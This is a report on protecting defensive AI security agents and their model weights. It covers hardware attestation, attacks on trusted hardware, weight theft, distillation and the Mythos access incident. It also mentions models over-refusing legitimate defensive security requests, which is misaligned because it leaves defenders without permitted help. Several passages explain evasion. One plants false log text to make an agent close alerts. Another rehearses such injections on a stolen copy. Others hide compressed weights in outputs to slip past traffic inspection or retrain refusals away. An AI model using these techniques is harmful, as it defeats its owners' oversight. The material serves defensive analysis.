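Confidential computing keeps a program's memory encrypted while the program runs, so even the machine's operator can't read it. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment. In AMD's version for servers, SEV-SNP, it is an entire virtual machine. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) that the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a server, never receives the encryption key, and that the processor detects attempts to alter the memory.

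An attacker with full control of the server can't easily read or rewrite an agent inside a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. But the attacker can switch the agent off, because the hypervisor decides when each virtual machine runs and SEV-SNP doesn't guarantee availability. SEV-SNP also doesn't stop someone who breaks into the virtual machine through a flaw in its software, so the agent should run in its own virtual machine, separate from the programs it monitors. Its sensors still have to run alongside those programs, where an attacker can reach them.

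Before sending secrets to the agent, its owner needs evidence that the right software is running. Remote attestation supplies it in four steps.

The processor starts by measuring the software. It loads the virtual machine one page of memory at a time and updates a running digest D, a short fingerprint:

Dₙₑw = H(Dₒₗd, H(contents), address, type, permissions)

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a fixed-length number, called a digest, that changes unpredictably if the data changes. Altering a single byte or the loading order gives a different final digest.

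A separate security processor on the chip then signs a report containing the digest and the firmware version. It derives the signing key from secrets fused into the chip during manufacture. The virtual machine fills in another 64 bytes of the report, which can hold a hash of its public key and a random number from the owner. The random number proves that the report is new.

Next, the owner's server checks the report. It traces the signing key back to AMD's root certificate, verifies the signature and compares the digest with one the owner calculated in advance. It also confirms that debugging is off, that the firmware is recent enough and that the 64 bytes are correct.

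The server releases the key that decrypts the agent's weights or credentials only after attestation shows that the virtual machine's launch digest matches the expected one. It encrypts the key so that only that virtual machine can read it. A thief who copies the disk gets encrypted weights, and an altered agent never receives the key. However, the digest covers only what the processor measures at launch. Weights, notes and programs that load later need their own integrity checks, and each signed update needs a new expected digest.

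Large models run on GPUs with separate memory, which adds another component to secure. *CloakLM* (2026) describes how someone with physical access can reconstruct a model from traffic between the processor and the GPU, or read the GPU's memory directly. NVIDIA sells GPUs with confidential computing, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Customers mostly have to trust that it is secure.

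### Attacks on trusted hardware in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have broken these protections cheaply. The BadRAM attack used about $10 of equipment to make memory modules misreport their size, so that two addresses led to the same place and an attacker could reach protected data. AMD responded by adding a check when the machine starts. A later attack, Battering RAM, got around that check by redirecting addresses only after startup. It uses an interposer, a small board between the memory module and its slot, which cost less than 50 euros according to KU Leuven, the university where some of the researchers work. Battering RAM works only on DDR4, an older type of memory.

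Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended such attacks to current DDR5 servers for under $1,000. They exploited the deterministic memory encryption in server processors, which always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. An observer who can't decrypt the data can therefore still recognise when it repeats.

This was enough to steal an Intel signing key. To sign a message with hash h, the processor picks a secret number k and publishes r, which it calculates from k, and:

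s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

To calculate r, the program looks up values in a table, using a few bits of k each time. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of the table's entries, then recognised which ones the program used. This revealed k from a single signature. Anyone who knows k can calculate the private key, d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n, where n is a public constant.

With the stolen key, they could sign reports for unprotected software that appeared to come from a fully updated machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer. For a defensive agent, one compromised machine can therefore endanger secrets that have never been on it. An attacker could present a forged report to the owner's server, which would release the weights to a computer the attacker controls.

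The chipmakers don't intend to fix this soon. AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel also calls such attacks out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025), its security notice about the same attack. A real fix requires new encryption hardware, and Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for that in *TEE Anchor*.

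To carry out these attacks, however, the attacker must install the interposer by hand, and Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. A guarded data centre therefore still offers good protection against outsiders, though less against a dishonest technician or tampering before delivery. An agent in a captured vehicle has little protection, because its captor has all the physical access these attacks need. Its owner should assume that the enemy will eventually extract any secrets the agent holds.

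Attestation also has to show where a machine is, which ordinary reports don't. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an operator can produce a valid report while secretly running the work on hardware they can physically access. Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign a list of its processors' unique identifiers, so that the owner's server accepts reports only from listed chips. The check took about 5 milliseconds in tests and would reject a report forged with a key from an unlisted machine. But it works only if the organisation guards the listed machines properly.

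Shen and Qin's attack on Milan processors is more serious because it needs no physical access. AMD derives each signing key from a secret seed by hashing it repeatedly, with more rounds for older firmware. Since nobody can reverse a hash, old firmware can't calculate the keys for newer versions. Shen and Qin loaded flawed old firmware, used it to run their own code on the security processor and extracted the original seed. With the seed, they could calculate the key for every version and forge reports that the machine was up to date.

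AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depended on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. The earlier disclosure does little to help owners, because the forged reports defeat the checks for recent firmware. Shen and Qin demonstrated the complete attack only on Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. AMD uses different certificates for each processor family, so an owner can refuse to release secrets to any Milan machine.

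### An unmodified agent can still be deceived

A valid attestation report shows which software started on genuine hardware. Asad and colleagues stress that this identifies the software but doesn't show whether it behaves well. If the approved version has a flaw or a backdoor, attestation will still confirm that the approved version is running. The launch digest also won't reveal a break-in that happens after launch, because it stays the same. Kott and colleagues recognised this limit in TPM measurements and called for new methods of checking each part of an agent while it runs.

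Even those methods would miss a prompt injection, because it alters none of the things they check. An attacker could get the agent to close an alert by putting a false sentence in a log, even if the hardware protections worked as designed. Kott and colleagues proposed comparing what an agent observes with reports from other sources, which could reveal the deception if the attacker doesn't control those sources too.

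## Theft of the model and unauthorised use of it

An attacker can also get hold of the model and work with it where its owner can't watch. They might copy the weights, in which case the owner can't recall the copy, or train an imitation on the model's answers. They might also use the model through someone else's access, such as a stolen login, which the owner can cancel.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What they end up with | Main controls |
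|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Access to a machine that can read them, and a way to move the file out | The model itself, permanently and unmonitored | Few copies, narrow interfaces, two-person approval, limits on outgoing data |
| Imitating the answers | Thousands of answers, usually through customer accounts | A weaker model that resembles the original in chosen areas | Identity checks, query limits, hiding the model's reasoning |
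| Using someone else's access | A working key or login, and the model's address | Full use of the model until the owner cuts it off | Vetting, credentials tied to approved devices, monitoring |

### What a stolen model is good for

A model that finds software flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations for defensive work. In tests it had found thousands of unknown flaws, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look for remote code execution flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning. Mozilla used the model to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026). A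 thief with the same model could have found many of those flaws before Mozilla fixed them.

Some of the safeguards on these models are separate from the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on a document from the company, notes that Fable 5, a model open to the public, has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5. Fable 5 has broader coverage by blocking classifiers, separate programs that stop dangerous requests or answers. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, without any classifiers. The model might still refuse some requests because of its training, but a thief can weaken those refusals with more training.

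Training a defence agent by reinforcement learning creates another target for theft, because the agent needs an attacker to practise against. The organisers of the CAGE challenges wrote simple scripted attackers. Lohn and colleagues thought that more realistic training might require intelligent ones, and found that all the major gyms could produce them. They warned that a leaked attack agent could do significant harm and that developers should delete or secure such agents. A developer could easily neglect this, since the attack agent is a by-product that nobody plans to sell. Deleting it would also make it harder to retrain the defender later.

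Attack agents trained in today's gyms are probably not very dangerous outside them. Lohn and colleagues noted that agents often perform poorly after even slight changes to the simulated network, so one trained on thirteen artificial computers would be of little use in a real company. The risk grows as gyms become more realistic. If an organisation trains its defender in a close copy of its own network, the attack agent in that gym has been trained to break into that organisation's network.

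Attackers can use a stolen defender to rehearse attacks, even if they have no interest in running it as a defender. Suppose that 1% of the wordings an attacker might plant in a log would cause an agent to close an alert. The attacker's first attempt on the live agent will probably fail and may start an investigation. With a stolen copy, the attacker can try 300 wordings in private, with a 95% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and then use only the successful one on the real target.

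Small policies are even easier to search. If an attacker can switch 20 of a policy's inputs on or off, there are about a million (2²⁰) combinations. Lohn and colleagues measured a millisecond per decision for the CAGE 2 winner, and at that speed trying them all takes about 17 minutes. An attacker who has the weights can also calculate how strongly each input pushes the policy towards an action, and so avoid most of the search.

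Rehearsing an attack on a stolen model is useful only to the extent that the copy behaves like the deployed system. A language-model agent's verdict depends on its instructions, memory and telemetry as well as its weights, and a thief who has only the weights must guess the others. The same model can also answer differently on a second run. If the product is on general sale, an attacker might not need to steal anything, because they could buy a subscription and practise on that. The vendor could see those tests, though, and might recognise them.

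### RAND's security levels

The usual yardstick for protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It draws on interviews with 32 experts and defines five security levels by the attackers that each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
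| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

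The levels are cumulative. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because a capable attacker may already know how to get through any one layer. Strength in one area doesn't compensate for a gap in another. If a less secure copy of the weights exists anywhere, an attacker can steal that copy instead.

RAND concentrated on weights because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. It cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. Running a stolen model of that kind would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). The interviewed experts largely agreed about security levels SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

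In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable. A task force of security specialists is now trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would be kept in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. A physical cap on the data leaving each enclave should prevent theft even if every other measure fails, and larger transfers would require encrypted storage devices.

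That design is for developing models and using them internally. A commercial defensive agent has to receive telemetry from customers and send commands back, so it couldn't run on a network with no outside connections. A government agency that defended only its own isolated network might come closer to meeting that design.

### How far developers have got

No developer publishes a verified RAND security level (SL). *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same point and gives only an estimate. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

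Anthropic has disclosed more than most, and its account suggests that SL3 may be a little generous. In August 2026 it said its protections covered criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states using chains of previously unknown flaws, adding that no frontier developer could stop them, whereas RAND includes insiders at SL3. Anthropic's current policy requires some protection against insiders and recommends SL4 for the industry, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but that recommendation doesn't show what Anthropic has built.

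AI Lab Watch, a critic of AI companies' security plans, reported that Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels from about SL2 to SL4 as models become more capable, but does not explain how the company would reach them.

Anthropic lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts and lists of permitted programs. It redacted caveats about six of them, so outsiders can't tell which ones have known gaps. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are at most as secure as the company whose computers hold them, so Anthropic's own staff may not be the weakest point. A customer of a defensive agent may depend on the agent's vendor, the model's developer and a cloud provider. *CloakLM* proposes to keep rearranging a model in GPU memory, which makes the model harder, but not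 impossible, to reconstruct for someone with access to the provider's hardware.

In October 2026, researchers' AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said no model weights were exposed. The case therefore provides little evidence of how well the weights themselves would withstand an attack.

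### Limits on outgoing data

A large model takes a long time to steal over a network if the owner limits outgoing traffic. One trillion weights at one byte each come to 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending them at one gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours. If the owner caps outgoing traffic at one megabit (10⁶ bits) per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or 93 days, even if the thief uses the whole connection.

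| Model | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 winner, 20,938 weights at four bytes | 84 kilobytes | Less than a millisecond | 0.7 seconds |
| 8 billion weights at two bytes | 16 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 36 hours |
| 1 trillion weights at one byte | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 1 trillion weights at 1.15 bits | 144 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 13 days |

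The cap does not protect the CAGE 2 agent, because its weights would fit on about forty sheets of printed paper. The owner of such a small policy has to stop people from reading the file, and should plan for someone reading it anyway. Training a separate policy for each site might help, since an attack that worked against a stolen copy of one policy would be less likely to work on the others.

The last row of the table reflects *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). A thief can compress a model further than a company would, because the company needs the compressed model to run quickly, while the thief can accept a copy that needs repair. Brown and colleagues grouped similar weights, replaced each group with an entry from a short list, and then repaired the model by training it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data.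 A model with 1.5 billion weights shrank from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and lost 1.6% of its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

They suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink to 0.1 bits per weight. With that much compression, the trillion-weight model could be sent out in 28 hours under the one-megabit-per-second cap. But they based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, without repairing and testing the model, so it is much less certain than the smaller result.

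A slower theft gives the owner more time to notice. If T is the number of days the theft takes and p is the daily chance of detection, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 5%, a thief who needs 93 days has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. If compression cuts the theft to 13 days, that chance rises to about 50%.

Brown and colleagues assume that the owner also inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the weights inside normal answers to fake customers. The time then becomes:

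T = M / (c × E × N × s)

Here M is the model's size in bits, c is the factor by which compression shrinks it, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If 10,000 accounts each receive ten pages of text a day, about 240,000 bits, and 1% of that can carry hidden data, the thief gets 24 million bits a day. At that rate, stealing the trillion-byte model would take about 900 years, or 130 years after compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight. Images, audio and video can carry far more hidden data. A defensive agent reads a great deal but mostly sends back short reports and commands, so its owner can set a tight limit on its output without interfering with its work.

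RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on how much data a server can send. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Which view is right probably depends on what the server has to send. Anthropic included outgoing bandwidth controls in the protections it introduced in 2025. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such limits with customer identity checks and a rule that a server may send a message only in reply to a request.

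If prevention fails, a watermark in the weights can help the owner show that a model found elsewhere came from theirs. Brown and colleagues found that watermarking needed few resources and was reasonably robust, and preferred it to the other defences they tested. It would be useful against a company that sold a stolen model, but not against an intelligence service that used one to rehearse attacks in private, because the owner would never be able to examine that copy.

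### Imitating a model from its answers

An attacker who can't reach the weights can try to work out what the model does from its answers. This is called model extraction. Brown and colleagues give the example of a 2016 attack in which Tramèr and colleagues recovered the exact weights of a logistic classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

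The attacker chooses the inputs x and sees p, so each answer gives one equation for the unknown weights w and b. If the model has n input features, n + 1 suitable queries are enough to recover them all. An attacker could therefore recover all the weights of a malware detector of this type with 62 features after 63 queries. Returning only "harmful" or "harmless" instead of an exact probability makes this much harder, because each answer reveals far less.

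Nobody can solve a large language model this way, although Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact final layer of one in 2024. Attackers usually use distillation instead, collecting a model's answers and training another model to produce similar ones. Developers also do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The imitation generally performs much worse than the original, so a method that evades the imitation may fail against the real defender.

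Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists distillation among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and uses them to improve a model's performance in a high-risk area such as cyber offence.

Rate limits can't do much to stop an attacker from collecting 10,000 transcripts to copy a model. RAND recommends limiting queries per credential from SL3 upwards. With a limit of 100 transcripts a day, one account would need 100 days to collect 10,000, but 200 accounts could collect 50 each and finish in a day. A lower limit would soon affect real customers. A SOC that sends its agent 1,000 alerts a day generates 10,000 transcripts in ten days of legitimate use.

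Anthropic therefore also tries to make the answers less useful for training other models. It shows summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, a smaller model also shortens and rewrites the main model's remarks between tool calls. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on real transcripts and measured how much they improved. The defences clearly reduced the gains in agentic coding and cyber tasks, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences' resistance to deliberate bypass as "not yet highly robust".

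Withholding a defensive agent's full reasoning to deter imitation conflicts with the need for records that people can audit. An analyst deciding whether the agent was right to close a case wants the same full reasoning that an imitator does. A vendor could keep the full reasoning and release it only for investigations, but the customer would then have to trust the vendor to store it safely and hand it over.

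Most outside attackers can't see any of this text. They see only whether the agent isolated a machine or left it alone, so distilling a defensive agent usually requires an account with a customer or the vendor.

### How outsiders used Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using it without permission since the first day. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor's environment.

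Other details come from Bloomberg. The group met in a private Discord channel for collecting information about unreleased models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named others, helped by information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They had reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks.

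A week later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), cited public reports that three people were involved. By then, Anthropic had said publicly that it had revoked the access and had no other concerns about access control.

In August, Anthropic gave a fuller account of what is probably the same incident. After an outside tip in April, it confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a secret that lets a program use a service. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks. Anthropic closed the route within a day and said that nobody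 had taken model weights or reached customer data.

The month, the contractors and the two weeks match Bloomberg's story, but neither account of the August disclosure explicitly links it to that story. A guessed address and a stolen key are compatible, since an outsider would need the address to find the model and the key to use it. However, Bloomberg described the group as still having access, whereas Anthropic said it contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Bloomberg may have seen its demonstration before Anthropic knew about the incident.

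The quick response did little to shorten the exposure, because Anthropic needed an outside tip to discover it. The human-feedback platforms that contractors used had also been running without blocking classifiers for biology since May 2025, and the setting that turned off blocking had also turned off the logging of flagged requests. Outside vendors had vetted the about 50,000 people who had access through those platforms. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning biological misuse.

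Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or API key against that customer's systems, and caught several cases only by comparing many requests over time. A request to list a company's unpatched servers looks normal coming from its defensive agent, so a single request may not reveal that an attacker sent it.

### Vetted access and the defenders it leaves out

Developers restrict their strongest cyber models to vetted users, hoping to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, began with 12 partners, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other organisations received access, and Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic later limited Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

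Such programmes leave out most of the people who defend networks. Cal-CSIC warned California's public bodies that models like Mythos would leave them less time to patch, and advised them to adopt AI tools. A county or a small hospital would have had little chance of being among Glasswing's first fifty or so organisations. A narrow programme can still protect outsiders indirectly, since anyone who updates Firefox benefits from Mozilla's 271 fixes, but those fixes don't help a hospital find mistakes in its own network settings.

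Everyone else can use Fable 5, which may block cyber questions and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about exploits, so the rate for security teams is probably much higher. The high refusal rates in *Defensive Refusal Bias* support this. The security blogger also considers some freely available models, such as GLM 5.3, equally capable. If that is even nearly true, the restrictions may hinder honest defenders more than attackers, who can download a model.

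Monitoring also excludes some defenders. Forrester reports that Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company wants to detect campaigns whose individual requests look harmless. But a defensive agent's requests can contain logs and descriptions of unpatched flaws, which some customers can't allow a supplier to keep. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system that combines zero retention with automated monitoring, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. The system will have to detect slow campaigns without searching old requests.

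Giving more defenders access also increases the chance of a leak. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to Mythos and that a leak was bound to happen. If 2,000 people each have a one in a thousand chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group got in.

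At these odds, a developer should expect some credentials to leak, however short its list is. Keys that work only from approved devices and networks would make most leaked ones useless to outsiders. They would do less against a contractor who misuses the model from an approved machine, so the developer also needs records of what each person asked the model to do.

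## Leaks of what the defender knows

Records of what people ask a model help its developer trace misuse, but a defensive agent's records also describe the network it protects, so an attacker who reads them may not need the model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five agencies from allied countries, warns that agents are attractive targets because they gather prompts, company data and keys in one place.

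| What the agent accumulates | What it is worth to an attacker | When it loses its value |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Ways in, often already ranked by severity | When the owner installs the fix |
| Network maps | The route from a weak laptop to an important server | Slowly, as the network changes |
| Detection rules and thresholds | How much activity goes unnoticed | When the owner changes the rules |
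| Incident notes | Which past attacks worked and how fast the SOC responded | Over months or years |
| Credentials seen in logs | Immediate access under a legitimate name | When the owner replaces them |
| Long-term memory | Habits and exceptions, such as the finance department's monthly script | When the habit or exception ends |

Some of this knowledge lets an attacker skip the steps that usually give intruders away. Searching for files and network locations set off alerts in every EvilEDR pairing, and a stolen network map would make much of that searching unnecessary. Knowing the alert thresholds also helps an attacker avoid detection. If a rule raises an alert after ten failed logins to one account within five minutes, an attacker who knows this can make nine attempts every five minutes, or 2,592 a day, without triggering it.

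Credentials are the easiest leaked information to use, and attackers have automated the search for them. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used an AI framework called ARTEX to look for application secrets on GitHub. Their agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the victims' organisations.

### How the knowledge gets out

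An agent can leak information by giving it to the wrong person. A SOC analyst has good reason to ask which servers lack a patch, but a temporary helpdesk worker using the same chat window may not. Both get the same answer if the agent's tools check only the agent's permissions and not those of the person asking.

Tool calls can leak data even when no attacker is involved. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reports that coding agents put more than 13,000 images in public repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. A defensive agent could similarly expose data by attaching a log to a public bug report. Attackers can also plant instructions that trigger such a leak.

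If a vendor shares an agent's memory across customers so that they all benefit from what it learns, one customer's information can leak to another. A note about one hospital's unpatched login server might help the agent recognise the same problem at a second hospital, but it might also appear in the second hospital's report. Notes can also leak within one company, for example from a confidential investigation of an employee into an unrelated case.

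Stored prompts and traces contain many copies of whatever the agent reads. Each call to the model repeats the earlier text, so a password that appears in the first of 20 calls can end up in all 20 stored prompts. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that repeatedly read entire configuration files over 10 sessions, although it needed far less, and leaked production passwords.

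These records often pass through a gateway, a server that relays requests between a company's programs and its model providers. Gateways hold keys for the providers and may also log the prompts. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed gateways in which intruders stole credentials. The supplier may also keep copies of the records in debugging logs, support tickets and backups, where the customer cannot see or delete them.

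### How outsiders could watch Microsoft's operations agent

The security firm Enclave found that the Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's product for keeping cloud services running, leaked information through its live activity feed. It has much of the access that a defensive agent would have, though it isn't a security product. It can reach source code, logs and incident-management tools.

PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure’s SRE Agent (CVE-2026-32173)* describes how an eavesdropper used a free Azure account to connect to a customer's agent. The account supplied a valid login token, the agent's address was predictable, and connecting took about 15 lines of Python.

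The server checked that the token was genuine but not whether its holder belonged to the customer that owned the agent. daily.dev's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* traces this to a setting that accepted accounts from any organisation. Once connected, an eavesdropper received users' prompts, the agent's reasoning, and every command with its full arguments. Enclave's researchers watched the agent return deployment credentials for working web applications.

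Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed the flaw on 2 April, and Enclave published its account on 20 April. STAR Labs' *Azure SRE Agent* (2026) lists Microsoft's assessment as "Not Exploited". Customers couldn't check that assessment, because eavesdropping left no trace on their side. A cautious customer would have replaced every credential the agent had displayed.

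The failure was an ordinary missing permission check, so nobody had to deceive the model. This supports the sceptical engineer's view that agents should have the same controls as other privileged software. A security specialist quoted on longform.social recommended checking that each caller belongs to the right customer and is allowed to see that particular agent, conversation and tool output.

### A growing list of unpatched flaws

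Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software, part of Project Glasswing, gives an unusually detailed public picture of how a vulnerability backlog grows. Anthropic's models flag possible flaws, and six outside security firms check some of them. Anthropic or one of the firms then reports flaws privately to the maintainers, the people who look after each project, often unpaid.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports Patrick Garrity's count of the findings in Anthropic's public ledger. After Garrity, who works at the security company VulnCheck, removed duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger held 5,276 findings on 2 November. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had not yet reported the remaining 193.

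A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure for the same date, with 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported across 680 projects. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include every fix that maintainers have released, whereas the 217 are only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The higher number is the better guide to what a thief could use, since a released patch makes a flaw less valuable whatever its status in the ledger. It still leaves 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch.

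That number has roughly tripled since spring. Openwall (2026) quoted the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, leaving 1,499 unpatched. Over the next 164 days, reports grew by about 21 a day and patches by about 3. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, treats this gap between finding and fixing flaws as a systemic risk.

The backlog becomes more valuable to a thief for two reasons: it contains more flaws, and each one stays usable for longer. If maintainers patch r flaws a day from a list of N, the last flaw waits N/r days and the average flaw waits N/2r. The total time for which a thief could use the list, in flaw-days, is therefore:

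N × N/2r = N²/2r

At 3.2 patches a day, clearing the May list would take about 15 months and clearing the November list almost four years. The November list is three times as long, but it has almost nine times as many flaw-days. The flaw-day count overstates the danger if maintainers patch the worst flaws first, as they should. It also leaves out the time users take to install a patch after its release.

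Many of the reports may be of little use. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without having an outside firm check them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were low-severity. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. If the same share of the November backlog were exploitable, attackers could use about 20 flaws. Even 20 could be serious, because one flaw in a widely used program can give attackers access to many networks.

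VulnCheck also warned that the longer a finding sits, the more likely someone else is to discover the flaw. That is plausible, but the evidence it gave, a rise in duplicates from two to 1,670 between September and November, is weak. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another Anthropic finding, so one can infer little from the rise about what outsiders have found.

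Thieves would also be less troubled by false alarms than Anthropic is. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, because it lacked the people to do more. Anthropic has to avoid wasting maintainers' time with bad reports, but an attacker can run another AI model over the whole list, discard thousands of failures and keep the few exploits that work.

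For each finding, Anthropic first publishes only a hash of the full record in its public ledger. The hash lets anyone check later that the company hasn't changed the record, which names the project and gives the flaw's location in the code and the steps to reproduce it. Anthropic normally keeps the record private until a disclosure window closes. If the flaw is still unpatched by then, publishing it warns the software's users but also informs attackers. Waiting longer keeps the flaw on the list that a thief might steal.

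A company's own defensive agent holds a shorter but more specific list. Many of its entries are flaws with public patches that the company hasn't installed. Attackers can already read about those flaws, but they could learn from the agent's list which machines are still unpatched.

### FireEye and the Shadow Brokers

Defenders have lost collections of attack knowledge before. On 8 December 2020, the American security company FireEye announced that state-backed hackers had stolen the tools it used to test customers' defences. The same day, it published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules for detecting the tools, and a list of flaws to patch first. FireEye said the tools contained no exploits for unknown flaws. No large wave of attacks using the tools followed. FireEye's investigation also uncovered the wider compromise of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software.

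The US National Security Agency (NSA) handled its loss differently. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing NSA hacking tools. The agency never publicly confirmed the theft, but it reportedly warned Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows, which Microsoft patched on 14 March 2017. A month later the group published EternalBlue, the exploit for that flaw. On 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting hospitals in Britain. In June, Russian hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage.

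FireEye told everyone at once and gave them a way to detect the tools. The NSA apparently told one vendor, and most users didn't know why that month's patch was so urgent. The patch had been out for 59 days when WannaCry struck. FireEye's openness probably helped, but the cases also differ in other ways. The NSA's collection included flaws that vendors didn't know about, and the Shadow Brokers published it, while whoever stole FireEye's tools seems to have kept them private.

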